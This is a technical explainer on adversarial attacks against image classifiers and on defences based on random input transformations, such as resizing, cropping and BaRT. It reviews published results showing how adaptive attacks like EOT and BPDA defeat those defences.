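Later methods refined the choice of splits. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes two of them. TREANT lets the user write rules for what the attacker can change, but it trains slowly. GROOT, which Vos and Verwer introduced in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), computes the worst-case Gini impurity efficiently. It also has a parameter for the share of inputs an attacker is expected to alter, which lets the user decide how much accuracy on unaltered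 inputs to give up.

Adding adversarial examples to the training data takes less computation. Rajhans and Khawarev did this with examples from the Square attack, and XGBoost's average accuracy under that attack on phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755. The random forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 0.184 to 0.340, which is still poor, and the random forest on phishing data got slightly worse.

Ding and colleagues tried something similar with a hybrid that replaced only the last few layers of AlexNet. At first, 32.8% of the examples made on the original network fooled the hybrid. Adversarial training of the network left that figure at about 33%, although the attack then needed larger changes to the image. Training the forest on C&W examples cut the figure to 16.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the test examples came from the same attack as the training examples, so the result doesn't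 show how well the forest would resist a different attack.

Robust splitting would be harder to apply to a hybrid because it requires a bound on how far an attacker can move each of the forest's inputs. For raw pixels, that bound is ε. In a hybrid, the inputs are the network's activations, and a change of 8/255 in the pixels can shift some activations a lot and others hardly at all, by amounts that differ from image to image. The owner would first have to work out bounds for those shifts, and if the bounds were too wide, the forest would lose accuracy by protecting against changes that no attacker could make.

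## Why would randomly transforming the image help?

Unlike a random forest, which acts after the network, random transformations change the image before it enters the network. The system might rotate the image by a few degrees, resize it, blur it or add noise. A cat rotated by three degrees is still a cat, but an adversarial perturbation is tuned to particular pixels and may stop working once the image has moved.

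In the weighted-sum example earlier, a deliberate perturbation moved the score by about 96 times the average weight, while random noise of the same size moved it by only 1.7 times the average weight. Suppose the system shifts the altered image one pixel to the right, so that each change is multiplied by the weight of a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights had unrelated signs, the perturbation would move the score no more than the noise. In real networks, neighbouring pixels have related effects, so the perturbation usually keeps part of its effect.

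### The general rule

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write this kind of defence as a single formula. Let $\theta$ be the random settings (which transformations to apply, and how strongly), $t(x;\theta)$ the transformed copy of image $x$, and $f$ the network, which outputs logits. The defended classifier is

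$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[\mathrm{softmax}\, f(t(x;\theta))\big]$$

This is the average of the network's probabilities over all possible settings. There are far too many settings to try, so the system draws $n$ of them and averages over those:

$$g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{softmax}\, f(t(x;\theta_i))$$

The predicted label is the class with the highest average.

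The system can also combine the copies' predictions by majority vote, where each copy counts as one vote for its top class, or by adding up the logits and picking the class with the largest total. The invented example below uses four copies of one image. Each cell gives the logit, then the probability.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 8 (99.9%) | 1 (0.1%) | 0 (0.0%) | cat |
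| Copy 2 | 1 (11.4%) | 3 (84.4%) | 0 (4.2%) | dog |
| Copy 3 | 0 (9.0%) | 2 (66.5%) | 1 (24.5%) | dog |
| Copy 4 | 2 (24.5%) | 3 (66.5%) | 1 (9.0%) | dog |
| Sum of logits | 11 | 9 | 2 | |
| Average probability | 36.2% | 54.4% | 9.4% | |

The majority vote (3 to 1) and the average probability both give "dog", but the summed logits give "cat". Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits the influence of any single copy, but logits have no upper limit, so one very confident copy can outweigh three others. Averaged probabilities can also disagree with the vote. If "dog" had beaten "cat" by only 45% to 40% in each of the last three copies, the average would have favoured "cat".

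No fixed rule for combining the predictions on the copies is right in every case, because the most confident prediction may come from a copy where the perturbation survived or from one where it didn't. Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities worked better than a majority vote in their experiments. The augmented random forest learns from examples how to combine the logits of all the copies, instead of using a fixed rule.

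### Disturbing the perturbation and averaging the copies

A random transformation can help in two ways. It can disturb a perturbation that the attacker has already fixed, which takes only one transformed copy. Averaging predictions over many transformed copies can also make the label depend less on which random settings the system drew.

When there are only two classes, a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of an attacked image helps if the network classifies most of the possible copies correctly, and hurts if it misclassifies most of them. If the network gets 70% of the copies right, a single random copy gives the right label 70% of the time, a vote of three copies 78% of the time, and a vote of 31 copies about 99% of the time. If it gets only 40% right, a vote of three copies gives the right label 35% of the time, and a vote of 31 copies about 13% of the time. However, to fool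 most of the copies, the attacker has to find one perturbation that works across many versions of the image, which is usually harder than fooling one version.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two steps in front of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The system resizes a 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330, then places it at a random position on a 331 by 331 black square. An image of size $r$ has $(332-r)^2$ possible positions, and summing over all sizes gives 12,528 different versions of each image. The network receives just one of them and needs no retraining.

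The team tested three attackers on images that all the networks originally classified correctly. The first ignores the defence. The second knows about it and attacks a single version, with the image in the centre. The third attacks 21 versions at once, using five sizes and up to five positions. The table gives accuracy with the defence for two networks, the ordinary Inception-v3 and one with adversarial training. FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 10 brightness steps out of 255.

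| | Without the defence | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker uses 1 version | Attacker uses 21 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, FGSM | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception-v3, C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM | 90.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 0.2% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
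| Adversarially trained, C&W | 0.9% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

The figures in the last column are much lower, and for FGSM on Inception-v3 the benefit is gone. Xie and colleagues call this a very strong attack, because attacking all 12,528 versions at once would be computationally impossible. But Athalye and colleagues soon broke the defence with EOT, which needs only a random sample of them.

One of the team's smaller experiments tested the effect of disturbing a fixed perturbation without averaging or randomness. They padded 330×330-pixel images to 331×331, which leaves four possible positions for the image. The attacker used three of them, and the network classified the image in the fourth. This one-pixel shift raised Inception-v3's accuracy from 0.9% to 97.2% against DeepFool and from 0.8% to 70.2% against C&W, but only from 34.5% to 38.8% against FGSM.

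The difference probably comes from how far each attack moves an image past the class boundary. Images from DeepFool and C&W tend to lie just across it, so almost any disturbance can push them back, as with the C&W examples that Ding and colleagues tried on their hybrid. FGSM often moves images well past it. The 97% and 98% in the table therefore come from attacks that barely succeeded, and an attacker who made slightly larger changes could do much better.

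Randomly changing the brightness worked less well. Against an attacker who ignored the defence, it gave Inception-v3 an accuracy of 79.4% under DeepFool and 33.2% under FGSM, which is no better than with no defence. This fits the idea that position matters, because changing the brightness leaves every part of the perturbation in the same place.

Xie and colleagues also entered the defence in a public contest in 2017, combined with adversarial training. They averaged the predictions for 30 random versions of each image, about half of them flipped. The system classified 92.4% of the adversarial images correctly, compared with 77.3% for adversarial training alone, and came second among 107 entries. In the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the team says the method needs very little extra computation. The contest scored every defence on the same adversarial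 images, produced by 156 attacks, so none of those attacks targeted this defence.

### Rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the perturbation before classification. They compared five transformations:

- taking 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarging them and averaging the predictions
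- reducing each colour value to 3 bits
- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixel values and computes the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them
- image quilting, which replaces every part of the image with a similar patch of 5 by 5 pixels from a library of a million patches taken from clean photographs

All the attacks were untargeted. At first the attacker had access to the network, a ResNet-50, but did not know about the transformation. The 30 crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, while total variance minimisation and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. The most any of these defences could reach was 76%, the network's accuracy on clean images.

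Cropping had an advantage because the network had been trained on random crops. It had not been trained on quilted images, which look like a mosaic of small patches, and it misclassified many of them even without an attack. This is why some defences include retraining the network on transformed images. When Guo and colleagues did so, quilting withstood 80% to 90% of the attacks. They call this a black-box test because the attacker computed the adversarial images on the original network and had no access to the retrained one. However, retraining gives up the advantage of leaving the network unchanged.

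They then attacked the retrained networks directly, still without telling the attacker about the transformation. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of an Inception network adversarially trained on FGSM examples. I-FGSM applies FGSM over several steps, much like PGD.

| | Crops | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
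| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| C&W | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The comparison gives the transformations an advantage, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker had access to the adversarially trained network's weights, which contain its entire defence, but to only part of the other defences. The paper's headline claim, that the best defences stop 60% of gray-box attacks and 90% of black-box attacks, also covers only attackers who ignore the transformation. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed for the transformation to future work, and Athalye and colleagues soon carried out such attacks successfully.

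Averaging seems to have added little protection in the black-box tests. Combining quilting with total variance minimisation and random crops raised the retrained ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points under the four attacks, and by 2.1 points on clean images. The gain looks like a general improvement in accuracy, with no extra benefit under attack.

### A barrage of weak transformations

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) accepted that attackers could defeat any one of these transformations and asked whether a large random mixture would be harder to beat. Their defence, BaRT, has 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. It applies a random selection of up to ten to each image, in random order and with random settings.

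The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives it as $n!/(n-k)!$ for $k$ transformations chosen from $n$. If the 25 transformations can be applied in any order without repeats, there are 6,375,600 sequences of 5 and about 12 trillion sequences of 10, not counting the random settings.

Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against a more capable attacker than the earlier teams had. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they used FGSM, PGD and a white-box attack that combined EOT with BPDA, but no black-box attacks. The attacker trained small networks to imitate the transformations for BPDA and used up to 40 random draws for EOT. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives these results on ImageNet. "Top five" means that the correct class had one of the network's five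 highest scores.

| | Accuracy under attack | Top five under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 36% | 57% |

With ten transformations, targeted attacks never succeeded. The team's best-known claim, a 24-fold improvement over earlier work, comes from dividing 36% by 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained network scored only 1.5%, so the difference of 34.5 points is a better measure. That difference still depends on how good the attack was, and Sitawarin and colleagues later found that the attack's imitation networks gave poor gradients.

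### Fixed copies on top of adversarial training

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues used fixed transformations instead of random ones. Their system averages the classifier's scores for the original image and a fixed set of copies, which are flipped left to right, shifted by up to four pixels, or both. The flips and shifts only move pixel values, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient through all the copies.

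They added this to networks that were already adversarially trained and ran AutoAttack against the complete system. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose by an average of 2.04 percentage points over seven networks. The network trained with TRADES rose from 53.11% to 55.49%, and the strongest of the seven from 63.29% to 64.55%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average gain over three networks was 1.29 points. On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255, one network's robust accuracy rose from 4.23% to 6.44%.

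These gains are small, but they come from a much harder test than those of Xie, Guo and their colleagues. The attacker builds the perturbation for the same copies that the system will use, so the transformations can't disrupt it in ways the attacker hasn't accounted for. The remaining benefit comes from averaging over several views, which a single perturbation has to fool all at once. The figures are slightly inflated because Pérez and colleagues report the best set of copies for each network. For TRADES, the 13 sets they tried gave gains of between 0.23 and 2.38 points. Most of the benefit came from the flip, which added 1.70 points by itself, while one to four shifted copies without a flip added at most 0.52.

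On CIFAR-10, the transformed copies raised the robust accuracy of a network without adversarial training from 16.18% to 29.81%. The team used an attack budget of only 2/255 for this test because the usual 8/255 leaves such networks with almost no accuracy to compare.

Here too, the transformation has to match the network's training. Blurring the image lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy from 53.11% to between 45.71% and 50.21%, depending on the blur. A TRADES network trained without shifted images had a robust accuracy of 48.64%, and adding shifted copies at test time reduced it to between 41.39% and 47.04%.

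### The cost in accuracy and time

Transformations also remove information from clean images. The table shows accuracy without an attack, before and after adding each defence. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding, Inception-v3 (only images it originally got right) | 100% | 97.3% |
| 30 random crops, retrained ResNet-50 | 76% | 65.4% |
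| Quilting, retrained ResNet-50 | 76% | 69.7% |
| BaRT, ResNet-50 | 76% | 65% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations, Imagenette | 95.4% | 89.0% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 81.1% |
| Fixed flips and shifts, TRADES network on CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 85.1% |

Mild transformations only slightly reduce accuracy on unattacked images. Harsher ones can reduce it by more than ten points, which is a large loss for a system that is rarely attacked. One harsh example is Guo and colleagues' cropping, where each crop contains only 16% of the image's area. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 than on Imagenette, partly because some transformations work poorly on CIFAR-10's small images.

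Computing time grows with the number of copies, since each one needs its own pass through the network. The best set for the TRADES network had eight images, so classification took about eight times as much computation. The transformations can also be slow. Total variance minimisation requires solving an optimisation problem for every image, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, and BaRT takes a few hundred milliseconds per image when it applies several transformations.

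An attacker who needs to change only one image can manage the computing required to attack BaRT. An attack with 40 steps and 40 random draws per step takes 1,600 forward and backward passes through the system. NVIDIA treats the computing an attacker needs as an advantage of BaRT, because running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on one of the company's multi-processor servers, but that total covered a whole research project, with many settings and a large number of images.

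## What happens when the attacker plans for the random transformations?

An attacker who plans for the random transformations can usually defeat them, mainly with two techniques. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles the randomness, and backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles processing steps that have no useful gradient. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to cut the accuracy of the defences by Xie, Guo and their colleagues to 0%. Both techniques need more computing than an ordinary attack, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one.

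### Averaging the gradient over many draws

PGD follows the gradient of one fixed function, but a randomised defence is a different function every time it runs. A perturbation that works when the system enlarges the image to 310 pixels may fail at 325. EOT therefore looks for a perturbation that raises the average loss over all the random settings θ. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

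$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(t(x;\theta)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x;\theta)),y)\big]$$

The attacker can't compute this average exactly, but can estimate it from $m$ random draws. Putting the estimate into PGD gives

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x^i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(t(x^i;\theta_j)),y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

With $m = 30$, one step of the attack goes like this:

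1. Draw 30 new random settings, such as 30 sizes and positions.
2. Make 30 transformed copies of the current image and run each through the network.
3. Backpropagate through the network and then through the transformation, which gives 30 gradients for the original pixels. Resizing allows this because each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones.
4. Average the 30 gradients, take the sign, move every pixel value by α and project back into the permitted range.

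The next step uses 30 new draws. The attacker has to know the range of possible settings, but not which ones the system will pick.

The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is +0.1, but the gradient varies from draw to draw, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the right sign only 54% of the time, compared with 62% for the average of ten draws and 84% for the average of 100. According to *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on another randomised defence, evaluations typically use about 10 to 30 draws.

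Athalye and colleagues found that Xie and colleagues' attack on 21 fixed versions of each image had overfitted to those versions. EOT draws new random transformations at every step, so the attacker has no fixed set to overfit to. With ε = 0.031, it lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and produced the attacker's chosen class on every image. An attack counted as successful only if the system misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

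EOT also works when the randomness is inside the network. Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops some of the network's neurons, and its designers had tested it only with single-step attacks. An EOT attack that averaged over ten random draws per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at the same ε.

### Replacing a step that has no gradient

EOT requires a gradient through each transformation, and some transformations don't have a useful one. One of Guo and colleagues' defences, for example, reduces colour values to 3 bits. If the eight levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 255, values of 120, 121 and 127 all become 109. The gradient there is zero, as it is for a random forest.

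BPDA runs the real transformation forwards and uses a differentiable stand-in only when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. It suits any transformation $g$ whose output looks much like its input. The approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker transforms the current image $\hat x$, computes the network's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the original pixels as if the transformation had not happened.

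Suppose the network's gradient for the value of 120 is positive at the reduced image. The attacker then raises the value step by step, but the reduced value stays at 109 until the original passes 127.5, then jumps to 146. With a budget of 8 the attacker can reach 128, so the defence turns a change of 8 into a change of 37. A value that starts at 110 can only reach 118, which still becomes 109, so the defence removes that change completely. The stand-in gives the direction to move in but not the distance to the next jump, which is one reason why BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

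The forward pass has to use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

When a transformation's output does not resemble its input, the attacker needs a different stand-in for the transformation. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit is a step function of the pixel value. Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with a ramp that is zero up to the threshold and then rises linearly. The encoding's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own attack with ε = 0.031, but BPDA reduced it to 0%.

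Athalye and colleagues broke all five of Guo and colleagues' transformations using EOT, BPDA or both. Cropping is random but differentiable, so EOT was enough. Bit reduction and JPEG compression are not random, so BPDA with the identity function was enough. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they required both techniques. Even the strongest of the five had 0% accuracy under the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered, and every targeted attack succeeded. The attacks worked even though Athalye and colleagues didn't know the random draws. Guo and colleagues had attributed the failure of their own white-box attacks to the secrecy of those draws. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

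### Rebuilding BaRT

Raff and colleagues published BaRT, the barrage of random transformations, the year after these attacks came out, and tested it against both EOT and BPDA. For BPDA, they used small neural networks to imitate the transformations.

To check these imitations, Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette and ran the same attack with different gradients. Each attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and ε = 16/255. The table gives accuracy for a nearly complete version of BaRT and for one with only the differentiable transformations.

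| | Nearly complete BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned stand-ins for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for all transformations | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where available, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2% | 26.1% (all exact) |

The second column is the cleaner comparison, because only the gradients differ between its rows. The learned stand-ins made the defence look 39 points more robust than it was under exact gradients. They were even worse than the identity function, which ignores the transformations.

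Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that the imitation networks can't move image content very far. Each network has five layers that draw on pixels up to 2 positions away and one that draws on pixels 1 position away, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions. Suppose BaRT crops the top left quarter of an image 224 pixels wide and enlarges it to full size. The pixel in column 200 of the result then comes from column 100 of the original, but the imitation can use only columns 189 to 211. Its gradient therefore points the attacker to pixels that the crop removed.

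The team also trained the imitations on untransformed images, as Raff and colleagues had, but during the attack the imitations receive images that other transformations have already altered. BaRT applies ten transformations in a row, and backpropagation multiplies their gradients together, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole result. The training may also have stopped before the imitations were as accurate as possible. All of them had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, which allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, compared with the attacker's whole budget of 16. Even an imitation that closely matches a transformation's output can have a very different gradient.

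The rebuilt system did not exactly match the original. Raff and colleagues helped with the details but couldn't release their code or the network's weights, and Sitawarin and colleagues left out three transformations because of a patent, an incomplete implementation and slow running time. They also used ten classes instead of 1,000. Their results therefore don't give a corrected value for the 36% that Raff and colleagues reported on ImageNet, but they show that the attack behind that number was far from the strongest available. The 25.2% figure comes from 40 steps of a fairly ordinary attack, so a stronger one might lower it further.

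### Building the best transformation defence and attacking it

BaRT might have failed because its settings were badly chosen. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried to build the most robust transformation defence they could. They started with 33 types of transformation and used Bayesian optimisation to tune the strength of each, or the probability of applying it. This search method uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. In each trial, they trained a network on transformed images and then attacked it. A search could take up to 160 trials and about two days on two graphics processors. The final defence for Imagenette makes 20 copies of an image, applies 14 transformations drawn from a pool of 18 to each copy, and averages the network's probabilities over the copies.

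They used only differentiable transformations, so that nobody could mistake a bad approximation for robustness. Where a transformation involves rounding, they replaced the rounding with a smooth version,

$$r(x) = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is the nearest whole number. Ordinary rounding turns 2.4 into 2, with a slope of zero. The smooth version turns it into 2.064, with a slope of 0.48. The defence itself uses the smooth version, so the attacker's gradient is exact.

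The table gives the accuracy of the tuned defences. The budget was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

The Imagenette defence lost less than four points under AutoAttack, a demanding test for ordinary networks. A researcher who had stopped there would have reported only that loss.

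AutoAttack fails partly because each of its attacks usually stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong. With a randomised classifier, that mistake may come from an unlucky draw, and the next draw may give the right label. *Stochastic Security* argues that, in general, an attacker should average over enough draws before declaring success. Sitawarin and colleagues also counted an image as broken if the system misclassified it even once during the AutoAttack run, a rule that favours the attacker. Accuracy was still 77.3%, so early stopping explains only part of the failure.

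### Making the attack less noisy

PGD with EOT has exact gradients in this test and does not stop early, yet it left 70.8% of the images correctly classified. Sitawarin and colleagues trace this to the variance of the gradient, meaning how much it differs between draws. For a smooth and convex problem, the error of a gradient search after $T$ steps is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

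where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Halving the second term takes either half the noise or four times as many steps. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide, but in their experiments the attacks with less noisy gradients were also the stronger ones.

The first of their attack's three main changes is to the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss separately for each copy and then averages. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. In the earlier example with four copies of one image, suppose the correct label is "cat". The network gives "cat" a probability of 99.9% on the first copy and 11.4%, 9.0% and 24.5% on the others, so the slopes are −0.001, −0.886, −0.910 and −0.755. Almost all of the average slope comes from the three copies that the network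 already gets wrong, so ordinary EOT does little to change the one that it still gets right.

Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the logits over all copies, which gives a score $F_j$ for each class $j$, and then maximise

$$\max_{j \neq y} F_j - F_y$$

This loss is the gap between the scores of the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. Every copy has the same weight, however confident the network is. With 800 steps and ten draws per step, ordinary EOT reduced accuracy to 71.7%, and the attack using this loss reduced it to 58.3%. More draws didn't help ordinary EOT. In a shorter test with 200 steps, accuracy under ordinary EOT was 74.8% with five draws per step and 76.1% with 20. With this loss, the same increase in draws lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.

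The second change, the skip gradient method, uses the structure of the network, a ResNet. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input, so gradients flow back both through the correction and directly around it. The method halves the gradient that flows through the correction. Researchers developed it to help adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. That makes sense here because a network behind random transformations acts like a large collection of slightly different networks, and the attacker can compute gradients for only a few of them. The method reduced accuracy from 58.3% to 51.7%. Three other methods for improving transfer weakened the attack in most settings.

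The third change is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain PGD forgets each gradient after using it. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running total,

$$v \leftarrow \mu v + \mathrm{sign}(\hat G)$$

where $\hat G$ is the latest gradient estimate and μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. With μ = 0.9 the total mostly reflects the last ten steps or so, and with μ = 0.99 roughly the last hundred. Random errors tend to cancel out in the total, while a consistent direction builds up. The best value of μ varied a lot between defences, so the team used AggMo, which keeps several running totals with different values of μ and moves by their average.

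No single change was enough to produce the strongest attack. With the new loss and the skip gradient method but no momentum, accuracy on Imagenette was 51%. With AggMo but not the new loss, accuracy was 23%, and the attack took much longer to reach that level. Combining all three lowered accuracy to 6.3%.

The order of the transformations mattered almost as much. The defence applies them to each copy in a random order, but Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attacker does better by using the same order for all ten copies within a step, even though this makes the gradient slightly wrong on average. This change alone reduced accuracy under ordinary EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

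The variance of the gradient's signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but this small drop can explain the large effect. The variance of a number that is either +1 or −1 is $1 - a^2$, where $a$ is its average, so $a^2$ doubled from about 0.03 to 0.06. A single draw has the more common sign about 59% of the time at a variance of 0.97 and about 62% of the time at 0.94, and small gains like this add up over hundreds of steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes attacks on many published defences, also concludes that subtle differences in implementation can decide whether an attack works.

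### What was left on CIFAR-10, and what adversarial training added

On CIFAR-10, the new attack did only four points better than ordinary EOT, and the defence kept an accuracy of 29.9%. An undefended network had 0% on both datasets, so the transformations seem to give some protection on CIFAR-10. It is unknown how much of that protection would survive a better attack. The Imagenette defence had looked much stronger under ordinary EOT, but nearly all of that apparent strength disappeared under the new attack.

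Sitawarin and colleagues also tested each group of transformations alone on Imagenette, using a 200-step version of their attack. Accuracy under attack was highest with noise, at 8.4%, followed by lossy compression at 3.6% and geometric changes such as cropping, flipping and swirling at 0.8%. It was zero with blurring, colour changes, edge detection and stylisation. The researchers expect the remaining figures to fall to zero with more attack steps.

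They then trained the network on adversarial examples made with their own attack. The table compares the results with ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, neither of which uses random transformations. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under attack.

| | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% / 6.3% | 81.1% / 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% / 8.7% | 80.7% / 41.3% |
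| Adversarial training | 78.3% / 37.1% | 81.9% / 45.3% |
| TRADES | 87.4% / 33.2% | 81.3% / 46.9% |

The transformations are barely more accurate than TRADES on clean images and far less robust on Imagenette. Adding adversarial training to the transformations helped on CIFAR-10, but the combination was still less robust than adversarial training alone.

The likely reason is again the noise. For an ordinary network, ten steps of PGD produce training examples that are close to the worst case. Against random transformations, even the new attack needs over a thousand steps before accuracy levels off. Sitawarin and colleagues had enough computing power for only 50 steps per training example, so the network learned to resist weak adversarial examples. The randomness slows down adversarial training as well as attacks. Training with a thousand steps per example might produce a robust network, but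 the team couldn't test this.

### When the attacker can skip EOT

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested many researchers' assumption that randomness defeats ordinary attacks and forces the attacker to use EOT. They did this by removing EOT from attacks that had already worked. They first attacked a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 8/255, they compared ten steps of PGD using five random rotations per step (with EOT) with 50 steps using one rotation per step (without EOT), so both attacks computed 50 gradients. Both succeeded on 100% of images when untargeted and on 99% when targeted.

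They then repeated five published attacks with a single draw per step.

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly dropping neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
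| Detecting attacks by adding noise | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

Gao and colleagues summarise this by saying that ordinary attacks succeed if they take more and smaller steps. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* shows that this is fully true of only the last two defences. The attack on random crops needed smaller steps but not more of them, and the attacks on resizing and on dropped neurons needed neither. The defence that keeps only the largest activations is deterministic. It makes the network's output jump abruptly, and the original attackers smoothed out the jumps by averaging over noisy copies of the image.

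The attacks without EOT computed fewer total gradients in four of the five cases and the same number in the fifth. For resizing and padding, they computed 200 instead of 30,000.

A single random draw per step can be enough for plain PGD because it adds up its steps. Each step uses a new draw, so errors in different steps partly cancel out and the sum of many steps reflects the average gradient. EOT instead averages the gradient over several draws before each step.

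The step size matters because PGD also clips the total change. This example uses the earlier pixel value, where one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, and assumes that the correct direction stays the same throughout the attack. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, a short run of wrong signs can undo much of the progress. Smaller steps reduce the effect of each error, but the value takes longer to reach the limit. The table shows this trade-off.

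| Draws per step | Step size | Gradients needed to cross the budget at average speed | Average position in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/255 | about 100 | 3.4/255 |
| 1 | 0.25/255 | about 400 | 6.6/255 |
| 1 | 0.1/255 | about 1,000 | 7.4/255 |
| 10 | 1/255 | about 320 | 6.5/255 |

Ten draws with a large step and one draw with a quarter of that step give nearly the same result for a similar amount of computation. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern: plain PGD did best with small steps and EOT with larger ones. AggMo also averages over successive steps, which helps to explain why it made such a difference in Sitawarin and colleagues' attack.

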